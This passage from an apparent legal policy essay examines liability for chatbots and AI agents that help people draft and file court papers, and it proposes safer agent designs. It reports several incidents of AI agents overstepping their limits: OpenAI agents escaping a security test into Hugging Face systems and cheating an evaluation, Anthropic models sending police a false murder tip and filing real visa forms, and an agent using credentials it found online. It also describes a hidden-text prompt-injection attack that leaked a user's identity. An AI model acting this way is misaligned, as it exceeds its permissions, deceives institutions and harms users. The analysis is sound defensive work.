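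Nippon answers that OpenAI, not ChatGPT, is the defendant. It argues that the way OpenAI trained the model shows its intent, and that OpenAI knew about the settlement because it monitors chats. The training argument seems too general, because a company can train a chatbot to be agreeable and keep people talking without wanting a user to break a contract. The monitoring argument depends on facts that Nippon doesn't have yet. Its complaint describes automated scans and human reviewers but doesn't identify anyone at OpenAI who read Dela Torre's chats.

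Nippon also cites *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 paper by Gervais and Nay. As Kalish summarizes it, the paper finds that AI agents persist, adapt and strategize without a person correcting them, behavior that the law usually treats as a sign of intent. Courts infer human intentions from conduct too, because they can't observe a defendant's thoughts. OpenAI replies that persistence isn't enough to show intent and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the result.

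OpenAI's account of another incident has made that reply harder to defend. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a security test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on their goal and said a model had acted to "cheat the evaluation." Nippon has put this account before the judge. It shows that OpenAI finds it useful to explain an agent's actions in terms of goals. But engineers also talk this way about simple programs, and OpenAI's wording doesn't settle the legal question.

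The theory doesn't fit Dela Torre's case very well either. As far as the complaint shows, ChatGPT wrote each paper because she asked for it. She was the one who persisted after the judge said no. The theory would fit much better if an agent had been told to get the case reopened, lost the motion, and then added Nippon to another lawsuit on its own initiative.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, think courts should judge AI systems by objective standards, such as whether the conduct was reasonable, instead of asking what the system intended. They would hold the people and companies that design and use the systems responsible. They accept that current AI systems don't have intentions as people do, but argue that if liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by replacing an employee with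 software. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view that year, when it rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own actions.

Focusing on how OpenAI built and tested ChatGPT seems the better approach, because a court can examine that more easily than it can decide what intent to attribute to ChatGPT. This approach would also suggest that Nippon brought the wrong claims, since interference with a contract concerns deliberate conduct, and the natural complaint about a chatbot that encourages a hopeless motion is that its maker was careless.

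### Carelessness and defective design

Eran Kahana, a technology lawyer, argues in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* that this is really a product liability case. In his view, the defect is that OpenAI didn't build ChatGPT to refuse when a request moves from legal information to legal advice. In *Architectural Negligence*, also from Stanford Law School, he compares this to the recent verdicts against Meta over design features such as infinite scroll, and says the failure occurred when ChatGPT told Dela Torre that her lawyer was wrong.

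A refusal at that point would have spared Nippon much trouble. It would also have failed any client whose lawyer was wrong, and such clients have few other places to get a free second opinion. A better test of the design would be whether ChatGPT's answers included warnings that judges rarely reopen settlements and that she risked sanctions. Nippon didn't address this in its complaint.

Product claims are also harder to bring because a lost lawsuit or a legal bill is a purely financial loss. Most states restrict negligence and product liability claims for such losses, and Illinois has had a strong version of this rule since 1982. Illinois makes an exception for legal malpractice, but to use it, a plaintiff might have to persuade the court that OpenAI was acting as a lawyer, an argument the product theory was supposed to avoid.

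Most other suits against chatbot companies involve physical harm, so they don't have this problem. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes a family's suit blaming ChatGPT for the suicide of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin. In another suit, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. If these plaintiffs win, courts will have accepted that a chatbot's design can be defective, but a litigant with only a financial loss would still need a way around the restriction.

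Vendors have further defenses. In a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker for court papers, because a user who asks for an answer to a lawsuit has revealed how she will use it. Companies also invoke freedom of speech, as Character Technologies did in a case over a teenager's death, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In 2025 the judge in that case was not prepared to treat the output of the company's chatbot as protected speech at that early stage.

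### What each claimant would have to prove

| Claimant | Likely claims | What they must prove | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Negligence, breach of contract, misleading advertising | The software was wrong, and she would otherwise have done better | Terms of use, her own failure to check, limits on financial losses |
| The opponent | Interference, abuse of process | The vendor knowingly helped the user do something wrongful | Knowledge, and the user's decision to file |
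| A regulator | Deceptive advertising, or a specific chatbot law | The vendor made a false or unsupported claim, or broke the specific law | Cautious advertising, limited staff |

The opposing party in the lawsuit has the weakest case in principle. A human lawyer generally owes no duty of care to the other side, because a lawyer who had to protect both sides could not serve either one well. It would be strange to make the company that owns a chatbot pay an opponent for a careless motion when a lawyer who wrote the same motion would face, at most, court sanctions.

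The user has a better claim in principle, since the vendor chose to serve her. Pierga points to *Togstad v. Vesely*, a 1980 Minnesota decision under which someone becomes a lawyer's client by getting legal advice that a reasonable person would rely on. The lawyer in that case had told a woman she had no malpractice claim, and she let the deadline to sue pass. A chatbot could easily give a user similar advice. But relying on it is less clearly reasonable when the product warns users to consult a lawyer, and Dela Torre would struggle to show that her reliance was reasonable because her lawyer had already told her the opposite.

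Suppose an agent leaves out the defense of the woman in the debt case, that the company sued too late, and she loses $6,000. To recover the money from the vendor, she would first have to show that she would probably have won with the defense, which means arguing the debt case again as part of the new one. If her last payment was clearly more than four years before the suit, she could show that with a bank statement. But if she lost because the agent missed a deadline and she had no real defense, she would recover nothing, since a timely answer would not have changed the result.

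The vendor would then argue that she signed the answer and could have read it. In California a jury can divide the blame, so if it held her 40% responsible, her $6,000 would fall to $3,600. Some states give nothing to a plaintiff who was more than half to blame. A factual error she could have spotted would count heavily against her, but the missing defense would count less, since she used the agent because she didn't know which defenses existed.

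Her contract with the vendor may matter more than any of this. OpenAI's consumer terms have for years limited its liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. The terms also require arbitration for most disputes. For someone paying $20 a month, the liability limit is $240, or 4% of her loss. Courts don't enforce every such limit, especially in cases of serious misconduct, but few people would hire a lawyer to challenge one over $6,000.

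### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

Regulators can act without proving that any particular customer lost a case. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer." It told customers they could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce "perfectly valid legal documents in no time." It also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations, given only the customer's email address.

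In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, accused DoNotPay of deceiving its customers. The FTC said the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer and hadn't hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

DoNotPay settled without admitting wrongdoing. The final order, which the FTC announced in February 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and to tell people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The order also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a human lawyer unless it has evidence to support the claim.

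The FTC succeeded against DoNotPay after a private claim had failed. MillerKing, a small Illinois law firm, sued the company in 2023 for false advertising and unlicensed practice of law, but a federal judge dismissed the case because the firm hadn't shown that DoNotPay had harmed it. Nippon, by contrast, can point to its legal bill as harm.

The order binds only DoNotPay, but every company that advertises in the United States needs a reasonable basis for its factual claims. A vendor that sells a deadline calculator should therefore have checked that the calculator gets deadlines right. A deception claim is weaker against a company that makes a general chatbot, promises nothing about legal work and tells users to see a professional. Its chatbot could have a higher error rate than DoNotPay's without the company having deceived anyone.

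### New York's chatbot bill

New York's Senate Bill 7263, introduced in April 2025, would have closed that gap, but its sponsors have since narrowed the bill. The original version barred a chatbot's owner from letting it give "substantive" advice in law, medicine and many other licensed professions if the same advice from a person would be unlicensed practice. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, notes that people could have sued the owner, but not a developer that only licensed the technology to the owner. Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that the sponsors wanted professional advice to come only from licensed humans.

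The bill drew strong objections in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argued that it was vague, covered far more than impersonation and left courts to guess where giving legal information ends and practicing law begins. Clark's *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (2026) reported that the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, said the bill would keep chatbots from giving people basic information and invite frivolous lawsuits.

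The sponsors rewrote the bill in May. The current text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), forbids an operator to "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional in a way that would be illegal for a human. An operator can't avoid liability by telling users that the chatbot isn't human, but it isn't liable if a user deliberately got around its safeguards. Operators must also display a notice that the user is talking to an AI, in type at least as large as any other text on the website. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day.

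These changes address most of the objections, but they remove most of the bill's effect on court papers. Nippon doesn't allege that ChatGPT pretended to be a lawyer. A chatbot could tell a New Yorker to reopen a settled case, and draft the motion, without impersonating anyone. The bill would mainly apply to products that are presented under an invented lawyer's name or as attorneys. That practice is worth banning, but most people who use ChatGPT for legal help know that it's software.

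The bill has not passed. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows that it has been in the Senate's rules committee since June 5, 2026, and that a matching Assembly bill is awaiting a vote. If the legislature doesn't pass it by the end of the year, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. New Hampshire has considered a broader bill, according to Forrest and Caravello.

### When the product submits the paper itself

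In all of these disputes, the software supplied text to a person. If Dela Torre had given an agent her e-filing login and told it to get her case reopened, several of OpenAI's arguments would be weaker.

OpenAI's most important argument is that she chose to file. With an agent, she would still have chosen the goal, but the agent might have picked the motion, written the subpoena and decided to continue after the judge ruled. OpenAI could then no longer describe each paper as her action. It would also be harder to defend the agent's work as speech, because the agent would be submitting documents to a court, not just producing text in a chat window. And an agent that had read the docket would have the settlement and the judge's ruling in its records. That still wouldn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about them, but it would make the company's failure to design the agent to stop look more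 careless.

The user would still be responsible. Ayres and Balkin's approach applies to people who use AI systems as well as companies that make them, and someone who sends an agent to do a job is usually responsible for how the agent does it. The man in the student loan case would probably still be bound by the answer his agent filed, but he would have a better claim against the vendor than someone who had read and submitted a draft. If the mistaken admission cost him credit for the $4,000 he had paid, the vendor could criticize him for trusting the agent with the case, but it could hardly claim that he had approved the figure.

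Vendors will probably respond by making users approve each filing and by putting broad authorizations in their terms. An approval screen that shows the actual document would shift much of the blame back to the user, but a blanket authorization to file without the user's review shouldn't, because it gives the user no chance to catch mistakes.

Opponents would gain less than users. They could more easily show that the product caused their costs, but interference and abuse of process would still require knowledge or intent, and a lawyer's lack of duty to the other side would still be a good argument against negligence. Joe Thomas's lawsuit is an unusual exception because Meta is both the opponent and the maker of the agent that apparently wrote the complaint. If the suit turns out to be baseless, Meta will have to pay lawyers to respond to it.

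## Designing an agent that files safely

A vendor can avoid many of these claims by building an agent that stops before it sends something it shouldn't. Current agents don't always stop. In 2026, Anthropic's models sent real government websites forms that nobody wanted them to submit, including a false tip about a murder.

### What Anthropic's agents submitted

On July 18, Anthropic was running a test in which its Claude Haiku 4.5 model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and sending anything destructive, but hadn't barred it from filling in and sending forms. The model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled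 in the tip form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area," although the page didn't describe anyone.

The tip went into the site's spam, so no detective acted on it. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after the submission, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

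Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that an Anthropic model was supposed to practice on a mock government form, but went to the State Department's real site when the mock page failed to load or the model closed it. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other unintended actions, such as getting around a fee to reach data. The company judges that these incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than earlier ones in which its models broke into outside systems. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the newer incidents to "persistence," in which a model that can't finish a task works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

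These incidents are only indirect evidence about court filings. They happened in tests, without a user who wanted something filed, and apparently none involved a court. Most e-filing sites also require users to log in, which Anthropic had forbidden in the Philadelphia test. A handful of incidents can't show how often agents do this, and stronger models may behave better.

The same failures could easily happen on a court's website, though. A model that invents a witness statement for an empty box could also invent a reason for paying rent late. If a clerk returns a filing because it has the wrong case type, an agent might try other types until the system accepts one. If nobody notices a bad filing for 81 days, most deadlines for fixing it will have passed.

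Anthropic's list of forbidden actions left a gap, as any such list probably would. It is safer to give the agent no way to submit a document until the user has approved it, because that protection doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

### Limiting what the agent writes

A guided form asks fixed questions and puts the answers in fixed boxes, as California's answer form does. An agent limited to such forms has little room to cite an invented case. It can still invent facts, since the Philadelphia tip also went through a form. The agent should therefore fill each box only with something the user typed or something from a document the user can open, and otherwise leave it empty.

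Forms also fail people whose problem doesn't fit the boxes. A tenant whose landlord changed the locks after she complained about mold may have nowhere on the form to say so. The agent could attach a page in her own words, which a judge who reads it generously will probably understand.

Motions often need case law, and a vendor can have software check the citations before filing. It would do better to block a paper only if a lookup can't find a cited case and the user has no copy of it, and to show any other problems as warnings. If time runs out, the user should be able to remove the doubtful citation and file the rest. Blocking every paper until software has cleared all its citations could hold up sound papers, because most of the passages that GPT-5 flagged in the test by Liu and colleagues contained no error. GPT-5 also needed an average of 15.3 steps to check each short excerpt, so checking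 a whole brief on the last evening would be slow and expensive. Garfield AI avoids the problem because its software can't propose case law.

### Getting the user to read it

Before submitting anything, an agent can show the user a plain summary, such as "You are admitting that you owe $3,000," and ask her to approve it. If the same model writes both the document and the summary, both may contain the same mistake. For a guided form, ordinary software can instead copy the amounts, dates and admissions from the boxes into the summary. The user should also see the full document, because that is what she vouches for.

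People often approve things they haven't read. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had 543 students sign up for a fictitious social network. Its terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed this and the other strange clauses. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen found in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014) that only one or two in every 1,000 online software shoppers opened the license agreement.

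These studies are a good reason not to treat a click as proof that someone has read a document, though people surely read a court paper about their own home more carefully than a website's terms.

Williams describes a better way to judge an approval step, which is to measure how often people accept correct output and how often they catch errors. Researchers have studied this for decades in cockpits, control rooms and clinics, but apparently not among laypeople approving court papers. A New York State Bar Association committee questioned whether "supervision-without-understanding" can work even for lawyers, but still told them to vet their tools.

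One promising approach is to ask the user for the important facts before showing her the draft. If the agent had asked the man in the student loan case how much he owed, he would have typed $26,000, and the mismatch with the $30,000 admitted in the draft would have stopped the filing. This doesn't work for legal choices, because a user can't name a defense she has never heard of.

Each filing should also need its own permission. When the user approves a document, the system could issue a code that works once, for that file and that case. If the agent then changed a word, the code would stop working.

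Too many approval requests would make people careless. Graciela Dela Torre filed 87 papers in about a year, so an agent that asked for her approval before each filing would have asked roughly every four days. She might have stopped reading the requests, and asking her would not have prevented any filing she wanted to make.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes a password manager that fills in the login itself, so the agent can log in without the password reaching the model. This protects the password but doesn't limit what the agent does once it is logged in. Anthropic also recommends a separate browser profile without access to sensitive accounts, including government ones. A user who followed that advice would probably not give the agent access to her court account.

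A login that covered one case and expired when the case ended would be safer, but courts would have to provide it. Agents can also use logins that nobody gave them. Cross reports that one of OpenAI's agents used credentials it had found online to access census data.

Users also need to limit an agent's access to files. Alan Tillman, who is defending himself against a trademark suit by Airbnb, was under a protective order, which restricts how the parties use confidential material. Before submitting Airbnb's confidential files to an AI tool, he had to certify in writing that he could delete them from it, keep unauthorized people out and store them securely. He did not certify this, but kept the files in a folder on his own drive and let OpenAI's Codex agent read it.

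Tillman argued that he hadn't uploaded anything. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that Judge Jennifer Wieland rejected this argument on December 2. She barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material and ordered him to pay what the company spent briefing its sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case or to strike his papers.

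An agent should therefore start without access to any files and open only those the user picks for a task. It should also ask whether a court order restricts them, though the user may not know or may misread the order, as Tillman did. Tillman also admitted that he couldn't vouch for what the provider kept in its backups, so vendors would have to supply that part of the certificate.

### Deadlines, caps and lawyers

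Deadline alerts cost little and may do more good than any other safeguard, since many people sued over debts or rent never respond. To calculate a deadline, the agent needs to know when and how the papers arrived. It should show how it calculated the date so that the user or a clerk can check it, because a wrong date is worse than none if it makes the user stop checking. The alert should go to the user's phone, since an agent that manages the user's inbox might archive an email before the user sees it. Alerts should continue until the clerk accepts the user's filing.

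A cap would limit an agent to, for instance, one pending motion and three papers a month. The cap would need exceptions for answers, responses with a deadline and emergency requests. It would have slowed Donald Sauve, who sent a Minnesota court 50 extra papers. But a determined user could switch to another vendor, so only the court could enforce a limit across all vendors.

The agent should refer some cases to a lawyer, such as those in which the user could lose her home or her children, even though vendors have a commercial reason not to send subscribers away. A referral often won't get her a lawyer, because low-income Americans don't get enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems, a figure Williams cites. The agent should therefore name a legal aid office that covers her area and keep working on the deadline until someone there takes the case. If a lawyer has already told the user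 that her case is over, the agent should treat that as a reason to pause, not tell her that the lawyer is gaslighting her.

### A record of who approved what

A good record would contain the exact document, the time the user approved it, what was on her screen and the time the clerk accepted the document. It could also include a fingerprint of the document, a short code that changes if anyone alters it. Software outside the model should write the record, since a model's account of its own actions could be wrong. If a judge asked who had sent a strange motion, the user could answer in minutes, whereas Judge Oliver spent almost four months on that question in Jesse Andre's case.

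The record would prove that she clicked, but not that she read the document. It is also useless if nobody checks it. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their website's records but found it only after Anthropic called. A vendor should therefore compare its record with the court's docket every day and tell the user about any paper she didn't approve.

### Reading the other side's papers

An agent that runs a case has to read what the opponent files. A language model receives both documents and instructions as text, so an opponent could redirect a tenant's agent with hidden instructions like Matthew Elliott's.

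The programmer Simon Willison describes an attack in which text on a web page got an AI assistant to reveal its user's name, home city and employer. The text, disguised as a security check, told the assistant to find the user's profile by opening web addresses one letter at a time, which let the attackers read the answer from the pages it visited. The attackers showed this text only to the AI assistant so that people would be less likely to spot it.

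A landlord's motion could contain a similar request to "confirm" the tenant's defenses by email, or a claim that the parties had settled and the tenant did not need to respond. An agent could comply without being malicious or unusually incapable, because its job is to follow written instructions.

The best protection is to divide the work between two agents. One reads the opponent's papers but has no login, no email and no access to the tenant's notes. It passes on only a few facts, such as the type of motion and the hearing date. The other can prepare and submit papers but never sees the opponent's original text. Hidden text could still make the first agent report a false date, so software should compare the date with the court's own notice. The tenant should open the motion herself if anything in the summary surprises her.

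### Who else can read the chats

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell an opponent in court, such as their landlord. In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from companies, so an opponent is likely to seek an agent's stored chats. On February 10, 2026, two federal judges ruled on chatbot conversations and reached opposite results.

The defendant in the New York criminal case, Bradley Heppner, was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He had used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defenses. FBI agents searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. Rakoff (2026) explained in *United States v. Heppner* why prosecutors could read them.

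Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers about legal advice. Judge Rakoff found that Heppner's chats didn't qualify because Claude isn't a lawyer. He also found that they weren't confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company pass user data to third parties, including regulators. Sharing the documents with his lawyers later didn't make them privileged. The separate protection for work product didn't apply either, because Heppner's lawyers hadn't written or requested the documents.

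The judge added that Heppner had given up the privilege for anything his lawyers told him that he then typed into Claude. People who get an hour of advice from legal aid and do the rest themselves may also lose the privilege for a lawyer's email if they paste it into a chat, as Dela Torre did.

In the Michigan case, a civil suit, Sohyon Warner was suing her former employer, Gilbarco, for race discrimination. She had no lawyer, and the company wanted information about her use of AI. Judge Anthony Patti refused the company's request. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI*, he held that people lose work-product protection only if they disclose the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. He found that using ChatGPT did neither, because AI programs are "tools, not persons." The Employer Handbook's *The Civil Case That Brings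 Some Sanity to the AI Privilege Debate* points out that the company had also missed the deadline for its request, so the judge could have refused it for that reason alone.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The federal civil rule on work product covers material prepared "by or for another party or its representative," so it protects a party who prepares her own case. Heppner had lawyers, and the civil rule didn't govern his criminal case. But Judge Rakoff wrote that the protection exists to shield lawyers' thinking, and a judge who took that view in a civil case might give a self-represented person less protection.

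Other courts have so far followed the Michigan approach. In March, a federal judge in Colorado protected a self-represented man's use of AI but made him name the tool, according to Kirkland's *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI, Protective Orders* (2026). Lewis Brisbois' *Subpoena For AI Prompts Of Pro Se Civil Litigant Denied* (2026) reports that in June a New York state court blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for the prompts of the defendant, Recchio. The judge also warned Recchio that his use of AI "frustrates the litigation, and cannot go unfettered."

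A self-represented person in a civil case therefore has a good argument for keeping her chats private, but the decisions supporting it come from trial courts, and other judges needn't follow them. Work-product protection also covers only material prepared for a lawsuit. If a tenant told her agent that she was spending the rent on a car, and nobody had yet mentioned eviction, her landlord could probably get that message. If she defends a bad filing by blaming the agent, a judge may want to see what she told it to do.

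Vendors could keep the approval record separate from the chats, so that a user could show a judge the approval without revealing her strategy. They could also keep messages about a lawsuit separate from her other conversations with the agent. Automatic deletion is risky because people generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit. The law firm Lewis Brisbois already advises lawyers to send opponents notices demanding that they preserve their AI prompts and logs.

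### A tenant with five days to answer

Suppose a Florida landlord sues to evict a tenant, claiming $3,000 in unpaid rent, and a process server hands her the papers on Monday, October 19, 2026. She has five days to respond, not counting weekends and holidays, so her answer is due on Monday, October 26.

Within the same five days, she must also deposit with the court the rent the landlord claims, or ask the judge to set a different amount and include documents showing that the landlord's figure is wrong. If she does neither, she loses every defense except that she has already paid, even if she has filed an answer, and the landlord can get a judgment without a hearing. The sheriff then has to give her only 24 hours' notice.

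On Monday evening she photographs the papers and tells her agent to deal with them. The agent finds in her bank records a $1,500 transfer to the landlord that the complaint doesn't mention. By Tuesday it has filled in an answer and a motion asking the judge to set the rent, with the bank record attached. It asks her what the transfer was for, but she is working double shifts and doesn't reply.

An agent that waits for approval would keep sending alerts, and on October 27 the landlord could ask for a default. An agent that files unless the tenant objects would submit both papers on Monday afternoon. She would be on time, but the papers could be wrong, for instance if the $1,500 repaid a personal loan. In Florida, her signature would also count as a statement that she had read them, which would be false. If she had already agreed to move out in return for the landlord forgiving the debt, the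 filing might wreck the deal.

Filing an answer the tenant hasn't read still looks less risky than filing nothing. Losing by default is close to the worst outcome for her, so the answer will rarely make things worse. Filing is the greater risk with a new lawsuit or an optional motion, because doing nothing usually does little harm and filing can bring sanctions.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a response the tenant has checked raises her chance of keeping her home by 20 percentage points, while an unread one raises it by only 12 because it leaves out facts that only she knows. If 80% of tenants reply in time, an agent that waits for a reply before filing improves tenants' chances by an average of 16 points (0.8 × 20). An agent that also files for tenants who don't reply improves them by an average of 18.4 points (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 12).

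But some tenants might not check if they knew that the agent would file anyway. If only 50% replied, filing by default would gain 16 points on average (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 12), the same as waiting. Nobody has measured how many people would stop checking.

A better design than either would have the agent ask its questions on Monday evening, when the tenant sent the photographs and was paying attention. It could prepare the papers within minutes and have her read them. She could then approve those exact documents for filing at noon the following Monday unless she changed her mind. If she went silent after that, the agent would still file on time, with papers she had read.

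This doesn't help someone who sends the photographs and puts the phone away. The agent should keep texting and calling her, contact a relative she has named, and alert legal aid if she agreed to that during setup. It shouldn't sign for her unless a rule allows it.

### A filing channel for agents

Courts could do more than vendors to make agents safe, because courts control how papers are filed. They could open a separate filing channel for registered agents. Each vendor would receive a key that identifies its software, and a user would link the agent to her case with a code from the court. Each paper would arrive with her name, the vendor's name and a record of her approval, but without her chats with the agent.

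When a filing arrives, the court's software would look up its citations and send back a list of any it couldn't find. It should still accept the filing, because free databases lack some real cases and a rejection could make the filer miss a deadline. The judge and the opponent would also see the list, which should save them some work.

The channel could also accept provisional answers. The agent would file the answer on the last day with a notice that the user hadn't read it, and the court would disregard it unless she confirmed it within a week. This resembles the federal rule that lets people fix a missing signature. Landlords could object that it gives tenants another week of delay, so the court should probably allow it only once in each case.

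Many of the pieces already exist, though mostly for lawyers or outside the United States.

| Part | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct connection to the court | Garfield's link to the county court in England, and private e-filing companies in states such as Texas and Illinois | A channel for laypeople's agents that names the vendor |
| Separate login | Filing agents for lawyers and trustees in Nevada's bankruptcy court | A login for one layperson's agent in one case |
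| Approval | Garfield's client approves each step | A code tied to one document, and provisional answers |
| Citation check | Free lookup on CourtListener | An automatic check when a paper arrives |
| Cap | Prefiling orders after repeated abuse | A limit on every registered agent |
| Off switch | Courts can end one person's e-filing access, as in Elliott's case | Suspending one vendor's software |

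If a vendor's update caused its agent to invent facts, a court could use the off switch to stop all the vendor's filings within minutes. But hundreds of tenants might have answers due that day. A suspension should block new lawsuits and motions immediately but let answers through with a warning to the clerk. The court should also tell affected users directly and give them extra time where the law allows it.

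Courts would need to hear about such failures quickly. After Anthropic's disclosures, a White House task force demanded that AI companies immediately report unauthorized behavior by their agents, according to Cross. A court could require prompt reporting, for example within a day, as a condition of registration.

Cost is the main practical obstacle. Thousands of local courts run on different technology, and many couldn't build a filing channel for agents on their own. States with a single e-filing system could start with answers to eviction and debt lawsuits, which are short and follow standard forms. High registration fees would shut out nonprofits such as Upsolve and leave the channel to the largest companies.

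Registration also wouldn't stop people from giving an unregistered agent their password. A ban on this would be hard to enforce, since the filing would look like the user's own. The channel for registered agents would have to be more convenient than sharing a password, for instance by confirming the deadline and reporting the clerk's decision immediately.
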